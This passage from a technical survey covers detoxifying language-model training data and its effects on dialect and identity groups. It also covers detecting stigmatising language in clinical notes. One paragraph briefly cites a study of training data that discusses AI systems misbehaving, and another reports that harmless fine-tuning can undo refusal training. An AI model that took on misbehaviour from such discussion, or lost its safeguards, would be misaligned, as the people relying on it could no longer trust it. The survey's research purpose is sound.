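score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original.

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much low toxicity counts compared with similarity. They rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned older models on the result. With GPT2-XL, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 42% to 18%. They did not pretrain a model on rewritten text, so the effect of doing so may be different.

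When the meaning of a text is contemptuous, a rewriter cannot remove the contempt and preserve the meaning. Suppose it changes "Addicts are scum" to "Addicts tend to be unreliable". The second sentence would probably pass a toxicity classifier, and it would get a higher similarity score than a neutral sentence. Rewriting could therefore turn toxic text into stigmatising language, so the developer should have people check a sample of the rewrites for stigma as well as toxicity.

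### Rewriting, refusals and labels in one model

*Safety Pretraining* combines several options in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 and turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then turned the dialogues into articles that explain why each request is wrong.

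After pretraining, each model was trained to refuse harmful requests, and all of them did so almost every time. The models were then fine-tuned on school maths problems, which can weaken safety training, and tested again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All the raw pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
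| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

The strictest removal gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues, who developed the model, think it had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to such text. The later rows do not isolate the effect of rewriting, because each also adds new material. The refusal dialogues in particular train the model in the behaviour that the test measures.

Tagging harmful text reduced the figure further, to about 8%. The developers inserted a tag at random points in harmful passages. During generation, the software can then check how likely the tag is to come next and drop the continuations where it is most likely. When the developers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the figure was about 30%, so tagging seems to work much better when it is used from the start of training.

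All of these figures are about harmful requests, such as help with fraud or hacking. A model that refuses all such requests can still use stigmatising language, such as calling patients addicts.

### What speaks for removal

Removing toxic text before training makes a model less toxic without later correction by the developer. In tests by Longpre and colleagues, on prompts that mentioned a gender, race or religion, the model trained on unfiltered C4 gave toxic continuations 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the most heavily filtered model. The groups that lose coverage to a filter may also benefit most from this reduction. Keeping toxic text makes a model more toxic until the developer corrects it, as the unsteered 4chan models show.

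The choice of how much toxic text to remove matters most for models with open weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can add steering, a guardrail model and further training. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the steering and the guardrail model, and can undo the further training, sometimes by accident, as happened with the maths fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence that removal is harder to undo. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, and then retrained both kinds of model on medical text. When filtering had replaced the removed text with placeholders, the model needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned one to recover its medical ability. When filtering had removed whole documents, it needed only 1.5 times as much. It is unclear whether this holds for abuse, which is more a style than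 a body of knowledge and may be easier to relearn. Removal also can't stop a model from repeating abuse in a user's prompt.

A model can also memorise toxic passages from its training data. Jiang and colleagues give this risk as a reason not to train on raw user content. For example, the model could repeat a post that names and insults a private person in an answer. Removing the post prevents this. Deleting duplicates, as Beam's developers did, makes memorisation less likely and loses much less coverage, because one copy of each text remains.

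### A direct comparison from 2026

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, compare removing, rewriting and labelling in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. They count a sentence as harmful only if it goes from a dangerous effect to a drug that causes it. They count the reverse order as safe because it warns about side effects. They trained a small model (135 million parameters) on each version of the data, taught it to refuse harmful questions and attacked it in two ways.

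| Treatment of the data | Attacks that worked when the attacker began the answer | Attacks that worked after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful sentences | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a dangerous effect | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Remove harmful sentences and label the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful sentences was not enough, because the model could infer them from the warnings about side effects. Removing the warnings too stopped the attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With a short "safe" or "unsafe" label after each passage, accuracy was 75.0%, and the model also learned to label its own answers.

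The artificial world makes the comparison clean, but it also favours some methods. Every fact in it can be reversed, and its labels are as reliable as its definition of harm, whereas real labels contain mistakes. When the researchers repeated the method on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, they used a small Qwen3Guard model to write the labels. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. The method teaches a model to stop writing after an "unsafe" verdict, so biased labels could make it stop when writing about a group that Qwen3Guard flags more often.

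*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies a different kind of unwanted text, discussion of AI systems that misbehave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's behaviour more than removing that discussion did. The paper suggests that developers add good examples, put bad ones in context and remove only especially harmful text.

### Matching the choice to the model

The case for keeping toxic text is clearest for moderation tools, which have to recognise it. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, the inverse filter gave the best recognition scores. A moderate threshold is easier to defend for open weights that people will use without a guardrail. In the same experiment, a threshold of 0.7 gave nearly half the reduction in toxic output that 0.3 did, with about a third of the loss in recognition.

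A company that will train its chatbot further and control how people use it can reasonably keep more toxic text in its training data. Its best option seems to be showing the model this text without training the model to produce it, though the evidence comes from the last stage of training one small model. Rewriting toxic text makes most sense when it contains facts that are hard to find elsewhere, provided someone checks that the new version keeps those facts.

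These experiments don't establish how much toxic text to remove from a particular corpus, but a developer can train small models on two or three versions of the data and compare their toxic output, recognition of toxic text and perplexity on writing by the groups the audit identified. Small models may not predict large ones exactly, but training them costs far less than discovering a problem after the main training run.

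## Measuring performance gaps between groups after detoxification

A developer has to test the model itself to find out whether filtering made it worse, because removal rates only show which texts were kept out of its training. The model may still learn a group's writing well if plenty of it remains, but if there was little to begin with, even a small loss may do real damage.

### Comparing losses before and after

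The tester collects text by or about each group and matches it as closely as possible in subject, length and source. For dialects, the best match is the same message written both ways. Two models then score every text, one trained without detoxification and one with it. If L is the average prediction loss, then

change in the gap = (L after − L before, for group B) − (L after − L before, for group A).

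Here is an invented example with two dialects:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 3.0 | 3.1 | 20 | 22 |
| Dialect B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 37 | 49 |

The gap in loss grew by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the ratio of the two perplexities rose from 1.8 to 2.2. The ratio is a better measure than the difference in points, because a 10% rise in both perplexities would add more points to dialect B's perplexity, which started higher.

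The tester then has both models continue prompts in each dialect and asks raters, ideally speakers of that dialect, to compare the continuations without telling them which model wrote which.

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules for comparing perplexities fairly. The models should use the same tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, because perplexity is an average per token. If they can't, the tester should divide the loss by the number of bytes instead. The test texts must not appear in the training data. Text length also affects perplexity, because a model has little context for the first words of a text and so tends to predict short posts worse than long threads.

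### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, made this comparison with GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They tried four methods, all based on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless:

- **DAPT** fine-tunes the model on harmless comments so that it forgets the toxic ones.
- **PPLM** uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations while it writes.
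- **GeDi** combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text.
- **Output filtering** generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

The table gives perplexities on tweets in African American English (AAE), versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". It leaves out output filtering, which doesn't change the model's probabilities.

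| Model | Toxic, White-aligned | Harmless, White-aligned | Harmless, AAE | Harmless, minority identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 70 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| DAPT | 222 | 156 | 540 | 425 |
| PPLM | 160 | 133 | 425 | 555 |
| GeDi | 202 | 95 | 328 | 384 |

Detoxification hurt performance on text with identity mentions. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. With all three methods, perplexity rose by a larger factor on these harmless tweets than on the toxic ones.

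The evidence on AAE is weaker. The increase on AAE is disproportionately large in perplexity points, as Xu and colleagues say, but GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was already 3.1 times its perplexity on White-aligned English before detoxification. The ratio rose to only 3.5 with DAPT and GeDi, and to 3.2 with PPLM. The gap in loss grew by at most 0.11, about half as much as in the invented example.

Increasing GeDi's strength widened the gap further, raising the ratio from 3.1 to 384.5. A method that almost forbids certain words gives a tiny probability to any human text that contains them, and a few such words can dominate the average, so the ratio doesn't mean that GeDi writes AAE hundreds of times worse. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the table uses a setting 100 times weaker.

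The researchers also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one by the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually made the text worse in other ways, and quality was consistently lower on AAE prompts. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations to be more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often for AAE prompts as for White-aligned ones. For example, GeDi continued an AAE prompt about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman with text about an unlimited number of visitors.

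Xu and colleagues attribute the gaps to spurious correlations in the labelled comments, where AAE and mentions of minorities are too often labelled toxic, as Dixon, Sap and their colleagues had already found in such datasets. DAPT then undoes the model's learning of this language along with the abuse, and the other methods steer its output away from it. The explanation fits the results for identity mentions well, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. They also point out that the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets, which probably accounts for some of the damage to every group.

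### Training on filtered text

Xu and colleagues detoxified a finished model, while Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also filtered the training data. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, filtered at toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Even the loosest threshold, 0.2, is stricter than any Longpre and colleagues later tried.

The strictest filter raised overall loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. The two models were bad at different things, though:

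| Compared with the unfiltered 1.4-billion-parameter model | Extra loss on least toxic text | Extra loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest filter, same size | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| No filter, a third of the size | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Filtering mainly hurts a model's performance on text similar to what was removed, whereas making a model smaller hurts its performance somewhat on everything. An uneven loss across groups is therefore better evidence that a filter caused the harm than a general decline would be.

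The test sentences about groups came from Wikipedia. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group, but filtering worsened its predictions of that text the most. The unfiltered model did not have these gaps, so a shortage of such text in the original corpus can't easily explain them.

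For AAE, there was a gap even before filtering. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets (perplexities of about 252 and 118), and filtering widened the gap. The two sets of tweets were not translations of each other, so differences in subject may explain part of both the original gap and the increase.

Perspective API scores showed a higher probability of toxic output for AAE prompts than for White-aligned ones, but human raters found no clear difference between the dialects. The API-based probabilities were 0.72 for AAE prompts and 0.59 for White-aligned ones in the unfiltered model, and 0.22 and 0.14 with the strictest filter. People rated 100 continuations in each setting, and the average toxicity for AAE and White-aligned prompts was 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. Bias in Perspective API may have produced much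 of the apparent gap.

The scores also became less reliable as models became less toxic. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective API rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. In the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Detoxifying further to eliminate such scores would partly teach the model not to mention gay people.

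### Transgender and non-binary people after alignment training

Both studies date from 2021 and used models far smaller than today's. Developers now also train chatbots on human preferences, which might repair some of the damage. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether bias against transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people survives this training.

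They compared four base models, with between 2.8 and 13 billion parameters, to three further-trained versions of each. One version was trained on example answers, one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and one on both in turn. The preference data was meant to make models helpful and harmless. Each model continued 90,000 prompts, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", five times, and a classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for gender-diverse people than for people with binary gender identities.

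| Model | Base | Example answers | Preference pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Training on preference pairs alone narrowed the gap in the Pythia models, made little difference to Llama 7B and more than doubled the gap in Llama 13B. Training on both example answers and preference pairs widened it in three of the four models. So alignment training did not reliably remove the bias, and the example answers seem to have been a large part of the problem.

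The classifier can't distinguish contempt from sympathy. In one case, the base model described a bigender person's transition as slow but important. After preference training, the model wrote that the person was "living a lie" and afraid of being fired. Stories of hardship and rejection were common among the largest shifts. Such stories may be sympathetic, but a model that usually portrays coming out as a tragedy still stereotypes people.

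A second test used 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences. In one pair, for example, the first sentence called transgender people unfit for professional work and the second said the same of a group with a binary gender identity. The researchers checked which sentence preference training had favoured, meaning that its probability rose more, or fell less, than the other's. An unbiased result would be 50%. In seven of the eight preference-trained models, training favoured the sentence about gender-diverse people in 58% to 92% of pairs, though it may have made both sentences less likely.

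Gender-diverse people were rare in some of the training data. A search for five related terms found 1,043 examples in one preference dataset, taken from Reddit, but only 12 in another. Ovalle and colleagues did not retrain the models on different preference data, so they can't tell how much of the bias came from these datasets.

### Dialect gaps in newer models

Tests from 2024 to 2026 still show dialect gaps, although none compares a model before and after filtering. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real AAE tweets and standard English versions of them. Perplexity on AAE continuations was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high as on standard ones, compared with 3.1 times for GPT-2. All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation even when the tweet began in AAE.

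Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because Gemini wrote the standard versions and models tend to predict machine-written text easily. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) instead hired AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 standard English problems in maths, logic, programming and planning. On these, Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.5 in AAE and 9.4 in standard English, a ratio of 1.9, compared with 4.4 on the tweets.

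Accuracy was also lower on the rewritten problems. GPT-4o's fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.5% to 81.0% and o1's from 89.2% to 86.6%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop came from the planning problems, and much of that disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The original problems came from public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training, so rewording of any kind could explain some of the loss. These models are now about two years old, and o1's smaller drop suggests that the gap may have narrowed further since.

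*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy losses of up to 20% across six dialects, but counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Gemma 2B lost 15.6% of its correct answers on one test when software changed the questions to AAE. Its overall score went from 34.1% to 34.2%, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. GPT-4o-mini's overall score on the same test fell by 2.3 points, which is a better estimate of the harm. Software that applies grammar rules may understate the harm, since Lin and colleagues found that AAE written by people caused larger losses.

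Models can also recognise a dialect without writing it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini continue interviews with AAE speakers. The prompts specified who spoke next and what the person would say, but did not mention dialect. A separate classifier found AAE grammar in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14 of the 100 real turns. Gemini with reasoning switched on identified AAE grammar best and used it least.

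Using less AAE is not always a fault. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE the chatbots used. But a model continuing someone's own words should be able to keep that person's voice. Models can also reproduce stereotypes about African Americans when asked to write in AAE, as Dunlap and McCoy (2026) found with three models in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*.

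### What perplexity cannot show

A small gap in perplexity can hide a large change in what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that act on finished outputs. If a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by no more than

−(1/n) × ln ε.

For example, a filter might let through one in ten texts about actresses and all texts about anything else. The system would then write about actresses roughly a tenth as often, but its loss on a 100-token text about an actress would rise by at most 0.023 per token, or about 2% in perplexity. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

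Average loss can also hide problems, because common words account for much of it. Magnusson and colleagues found that 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of one model's loss. A model could get much worse at predicting "transgender" with almost no effect on its average. Reporting the loss on identity terms and dialect features separately would reveal this.

High perplexity can have little to do with a model's knowledge of a subject. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection and 14 on papers from another. The first collection contained a lot of typesetting code, which the model had hardly seen in training. Unusual spelling, hashtags and emoji could also raise perplexity on tweets in any dialect.

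Perplexity does not fully predict errors. Lin and colleagues added typos to standard English problems until their perplexity matched that of the African American English (AAE) versions. The larger models still solved more of the problems with typos than of the AAE ones.

### Separating filtering from scarce data

Deas and colleagues found AAE underrepresented, relative to the US population, in every corpus they examined. A model can therefore perform poorly on AAE even if its data was never filtered. Comparing a model before and after filtering controls for this scarcity only if the "before" model's data is unfiltered. The baseline in the study by Welbl and colleagues may not meet this condition. It was trained on C4, which in its usual form has already been through the blocklist that removed 42% of the documents classified as AAE, so some of the baseline gap may also come from filtering.

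A developer with the raw data can separate the causes by training several small models. The losses below continue the invented example for dialect B:

| Training data | Loss on dialect B |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 3.60 |
| Unfiltered, minus an equal amount of random text | 3.65 |
| Filtered | 3.90 |
| Filtered, with harmless dialect B pages put back | 3.70 |

The smaller amount of training data accounts for 0.05 of the 0.30 increase. Putting back the harmless pages recovers 0.20, so the filter's mistakes on dialect B account for that much. The remaining 0.05 comes from other text that the filter removed, perhaps informal writing that also helped the model with the dialect. Each version needs more than one training run, because differences this small can arise by chance.

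The filter can't have caused the 0.6 gap in loss between the dialects in the unfiltered model. To test whether a shortage of dialect B text caused it, the developer could add new dialect B text to the unfiltered corpus. If loss on dialect B fell from 3.6 to 3.3 while loss on dialect A stayed at 3.0, the shortage would account for at least half of the gap. The rest might come from dialect B's more varied spelling, or from a remaining shortage of text.

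Outsiders have fewer options. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models that differ only in their corpus, and their benchmark includes AAE tweets. But the corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so a gap between two of the models could come from either. With open-weight models, anyone can compare the base version with the chat version to see what later training changed. This comparison is useful for AAE because De Timmerman and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which score answers during preference training, favour standard English even when the prompt is in AAE. But it can't separate the effects of filtering from those of scarce AAE text, since both affect the base model.

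## Preparing clinical notes for fine-tuning

A hospital that wants a model to summarise records or draft notes may fine-tune an open-weight model on its own staff's notes. Fine-tuning trains the model to match those notes, so it can pick up "noncompliant" and "drug seeking" along with the hospital's abbreviations. Unlike most outside auditors, the hospital has the training text. It has to find the stigmatising wording, decide whether to drop, rewrite, label or keep each note that contains it, train the model, and test the model separately for different groups of patients.

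### Why general toxicity filters fail

A general toxicity filter would miss most stigmatising wording in clinical notes, which, as Harrigian and colleagues found, looks like ordinary clinical prose. It would also flag routine notes, which are full of words about anatomy, sex and drugs.

In an invented example, a blocklist of sexual words would remove the note "Sex: F. Vaginal swab positive for chlamydia, treated today" and keep the note "Noncompliant with insulin, claims she can't afford it." Across a whole hospital, the blocklist would remove the most text from gynaecology, urology and sexual health, and a filter that reacts to drug names would remove the most from addiction medicine.

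This is an inference from how these filters treat web text, since nobody appears to have published a test of such a filter on hospital notes. A hospital can easily check it by running the filter on a few thousand notes and reading what it removes.

### Detectors made for clinical notes

Most clinical detectors search for listed words, then use a model to judge from the surrounding text whether each use is stigmatising. Harrigian and colleagues built theirs on 5,201 labelled passages from Johns Hopkins, with three classification tasks: whether a passage doubts the patient or calls them obstinate, whether it says that they follow medical advice, and how it describes their behaviour. The best classifiers used only BERT's representation of the listed phrase, which already reflects its context. The task is therefore similar to distinguishing between senses of a word, such as "claims" in "claims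 to brush his teeth" and "insurance claims".

Labelling thousands of passages takes a lot of clinicians' time. Other researchers took the public part of the same dataset, 5,043 passages from MIMIC-IV, and tested whether a good prompt could replace most of the labels. They gave Llama 3 8B a description of common forms of stigma and 32 labelled examples, and compared it with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on 3,543 examples. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall:

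F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The prompted model scored 0.90 and the fine-tuned model 0.93, but the prompted model used about a hundredth of the labels. For a hospital with few annotators, that is a small drop in score for much less labelling.

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge whole notes instead of single passages. They used intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the same database, and looked only for stigma about substance use. The model was 97.2% accurate on a test set in which half the notes were stigmatising.

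The labels came partly from keywords, however, so a model could do well just by learning the keyword list. "Etoh abuse" (etoh is short for ethanol, or alcohol) appeared in 16,630 of the 38,552 notes labelled stigmatising. Sethi and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 6,889 notes that all contained a listed term, including harmless uses such as a "junky" cough. The fine-tuned model had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for stigmatising and neutral notes) of 0.90, compared with 0.34 for a keyword search, so it had learned more than the list.

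An addiction specialist also reviewed 93 notes that the model had flagged but the annotators had labelled neutral, and found stigmatising language in ten. When the researchers asked the model to explain its decisions on the 93 notes, it reversed 45 of those decisions, so developers shouldn't rely on such explanations to learn why it flagged a note.

In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) studied notes on births at Mount Sinai in New York. Clinicians labelled 1,015 passages as stigmatising, neutral or "privileging" (praising the patient, as in "pleasant"). The best detector was GatorTron, a fairly small model pretrained on clinical text, which scored 0.96. A version of Llama 200 times its size scored 0.84 with an automatically optimised prompt.

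Prompted models are also sensitive to their settings. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* compares 12 combinations of model size, temperature and prompt on 3,643 notes, about half of them stigmatising. For the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, temperature made little difference, but including examples in the prompt made a large difference. At the lowest temperature, adding six examples raised the share of stigmatising notes it caught from 15.2% to 94.1%, but lowered the share of neutral notes it cleared from 98.3% to 47.4%. The six-example version was the most accurate of the 12 combinations, yet it flagged 73% of all the notes.

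| Detector | Labelled examples | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Most of 5,201 passages | Johns Hopkins notes | F1 0.85 to 0.93 on three tasks |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 3,543 sentences | MIMIC-IV | F1 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 32 sentences | MIMIC-IV | F1 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Tens of thousands of notes | MIMIC-III | 97.2% accuracy |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | About 600 passages | Birth notes | F1 0.96 |
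| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 6 examples | Notes from one hospital | 70.2% accuracy |

These results can't be used to rank the detectors, because the studies defined stigma differently. Some also gave the model a short passage around a suspicious word, while others gave it a whole note, a harder task.

### Other hospitals and other specialties

A detector that is bought or downloaded will probably do worse than its published score. Harrigian and colleagues tested detectors on notes from two hospitals, and those trained on the other hospital's notes had an F1 0.03 to 0.08 lower than those trained on the same hospital's notes. One cause was the type of patient. People in intensive care often can't speak, so their notes describe relatives more, and the detector from Johns Hopkins mistook comments about relatives for comments about the patient.

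The loss was much larger for GatorTron, whose F1 fell from 0.957 to 0.660 when Landi and colleagues tested it on 275 passages from MIMIC-IV. In the text, they call this a 44% drop, but the two scores give 31%. A detector trained on the MIMIC-IV passages, which cover many specialties, lost only 11% when they tested it on birth notes.

Some words change meaning between specialties. In the birth notes, "difficult" could describe a delivery, while in MIMIC-IV a doctor called a patient "a difficult historian", meaning that he gave a poor account of his illness. The sampling may also have added to the loss. The researchers sampled the birth notes at random but took five passages for every listed word from MIMIC-IV, so rare words were far more common in the second test.

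A hospital should therefore label a few hundred passages from its own notes, across its specialties, before trusting any detector. Many of the passages will be harmless. Clinicians judged 54% of the listed words in the birth notes to be neutral, and 60% of those in MIMIC-IV.

### Detectors that make more mistakes on some patients

The researchers who compared prompting with fine-tuning also recorded, for each detector, the largest gap between patient groups in the share of stigmatising sentences it caught. For fine-tuned models, the gaps averaged 7.7 percentage points by age, 4.6 by race and 3.7 by sex, while the average gaps for prompted models were no larger than 1.3 points. Fine-tuning gave the best overall score but less equal results. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain for small groups. A test set of 1,000 sentences would contain only about 14 stigmatising ones about Asian patients,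 so missing one changes that group's rate by about 7 points.

One possible cause is that a fine-tuned detector learns shortcuts from its labels. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, looked for shortcuts in the Johns Hopkins data. They measured how strongly the clinical specialty and the patient's race and sex were associated with the label, and how easily software could infer each attribute from the text. A model is most likely to exploit an attribute that scores high on both measures.

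For two of the three tasks, compliance and descriptions of behaviour, specialty was more closely associated with the label than race or sex was. A detector might learn to associate one specialty with stigmatising language and rely less on a passage's wording. This could still produce gaps by sex and race, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

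*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) examined notes on transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse patients. The best detector in the study wrongly flagged 26% of neutral notes on these patients, compared with 10% of neutral notes on others. A developer who dropped every flagged note would lose a much larger share of the neutral notes on gender-diverse patients.

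The researchers then chose a separate threshold for each group, which reduced the gap from 15.8 to 6.7 points and left accuracy at about 83%. But the test set was tiny, with the original gap being between 7 of 27 notes and 6 of 59, and only three notes accounted for the improvement. Separate thresholds also require the hospital to know each patient's group, and Xue and colleagues point out that the gender field in medical records is often unreliable.

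### When only one note in 40 is stigmatising

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which about half the notes are stigmatising. In a real collection, most are usually neutral, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If p is the share of notes that are stigmatising, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of neutral notes that it wrongly flags, then

stigmatising share of flagged notes = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

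Himmelstein and colleagues found listed terms in 2.5% of admission notes. At that rate, 10,000 notes would contain 250 stigmatising notes and 9,750 neutral ones. The most accurate setting in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* would flag 235 of the stigmatising notes and about 5,130 of the neutral ones. A hospital that dropped every flagged note would lose 54% of its notes, and only about 4% of the lost notes would be stigmatising.

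This calculation takes the rate from one medical centre's admission notes and the error rates from another hospital's notes, and the two studies defined stigmatising language differently. The calculation shows how much damage a detector with such error rates could do, but it doesn't predict the result at any particular hospital.

Better detectors do much less damage. Sethi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on notes from the University of Wisconsin. Macro F1 was 0.978 on a set in which half the notes were stigmatising, but 0.759 on all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72% were stigmatising. The score fell because the full set had a much higher proportion of neutral notes, not because the model judged individual notes less accurately. Its scores imply that it caught about 97% of the stigmatising notes and wrongly flagged about 1.25% of the others. Even at those rates, nearly two-thirds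 of the notes it flagged in the full set would have been false alarms.

The table applies each detector's error rates to the same 10,000 notes.

| Detector | Stigmatising notes flagged (of 250) | Neutral notes flagged (of 9,750) | Share of all notes flagged | Stigmatising share of flagged notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with examples | 235 | 5,130 | 54% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without examples | 38 | 160 | 2% | 19% |
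| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 243 | 120 | 4% | 67% |

The result in the last row is the most encouraging, but that detector's task was easier because many of the substance-use terms it searched for are set phrases. It might miss a doctor's doubt about a patient with fibromyalgia.

Some definitions of stigma are so broad that around half of all notes meet them. Under those definitions, dropping every flagged note would remove about half the collection, even if the detector made no errors.

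### Whose notes would disappear

The patients whose notes a hospital would drop are not a random sample. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospitals, which treat many people on low incomes. They looked for nine kinds of wording, including "combative", "belligerent" and "difficult patient", and found that 93,107 notes contained at least one.

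| Group | Patients with at least one such note |
|---|---|
| All patients | 3.1% |
| Experienced homelessness | 15.9% |
| Alcohol or substance use disorder | 15.3% |
| Medicare insurance | 7.9% |
| Two or more chronic conditions | 6.3% |

Dropping only the notes with these words would remove 0.6% of the collection. Dropping the whole record of every patient who had such a note would remove 3.1% of all patients, but almost one in six of those who had been homeless. Their share of the remaining patients would fall by about 13%. If a hospital drops anything, it should therefore drop individual notes rather than whole patient records.

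Patients with more notes are more likely to have a stigmatising one, which explains part of these differences. After adjustment for the number of visits and other factors, the odds of having one were still 2.4 times as high for patients who had been homeless and 3.1 times as high for those with a substance use disorder.

The racial pattern differed from that in the admission notes Himmelstein and colleagues studied. Gogia and colleagues found the words in the records of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. Their list left out terms for specific diseases, and their hospitals serve a different population, so a developer can't assume that the same racial group will lose the most text everywhere.

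Social workers, counsellors and psychologists used the words most, in 1.7% of their notes. Those notes are probably among the most likely to record a patient's housing, family and money problems, information a model would need to plan a discharge.

The loss could be far larger for gender-diverse patients. Xue and colleagues labelled 62.3% of the notes on these patients stigmatising, compared with 25.5% of the notes on others. Misgendering, such as "he" for a transgender woman, was the only problem in about a third of these stigmatising notes, and 41.8% of the notes on gender-diverse patients were stigmatising even when misgendering wasn't counted. The researchers found these patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the figures for this group cover only notes that mention a patient's gender identity.

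Dropping flagged notes also removes those flagged by mistake. In the study of settings, these false alarms were most common in long, detailed clinical notes, where the models misclassified neutral descriptions of complicated illness as judgmental. This filtering would therefore remove many of the most informative notes on the sickest patients.

### Dropping, rewriting, labelling or keeping

Dropping a note removes everything in it, including test results and diagnoses. This makes the most sense for duplicates, because doctors often copy text forward and another note may hold the same facts.

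Deleting only the stigmatising words keeps more of the text, but it can change the meaning. "Patient refused surgery" becomes "Patient surgery", which suggests that the operation took place. A stigmatising word can also describe a symptom. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" when he came round. "Combative" is on the usual lists of stigmatising words, but agitation after a fall can be a sign of a head injury.

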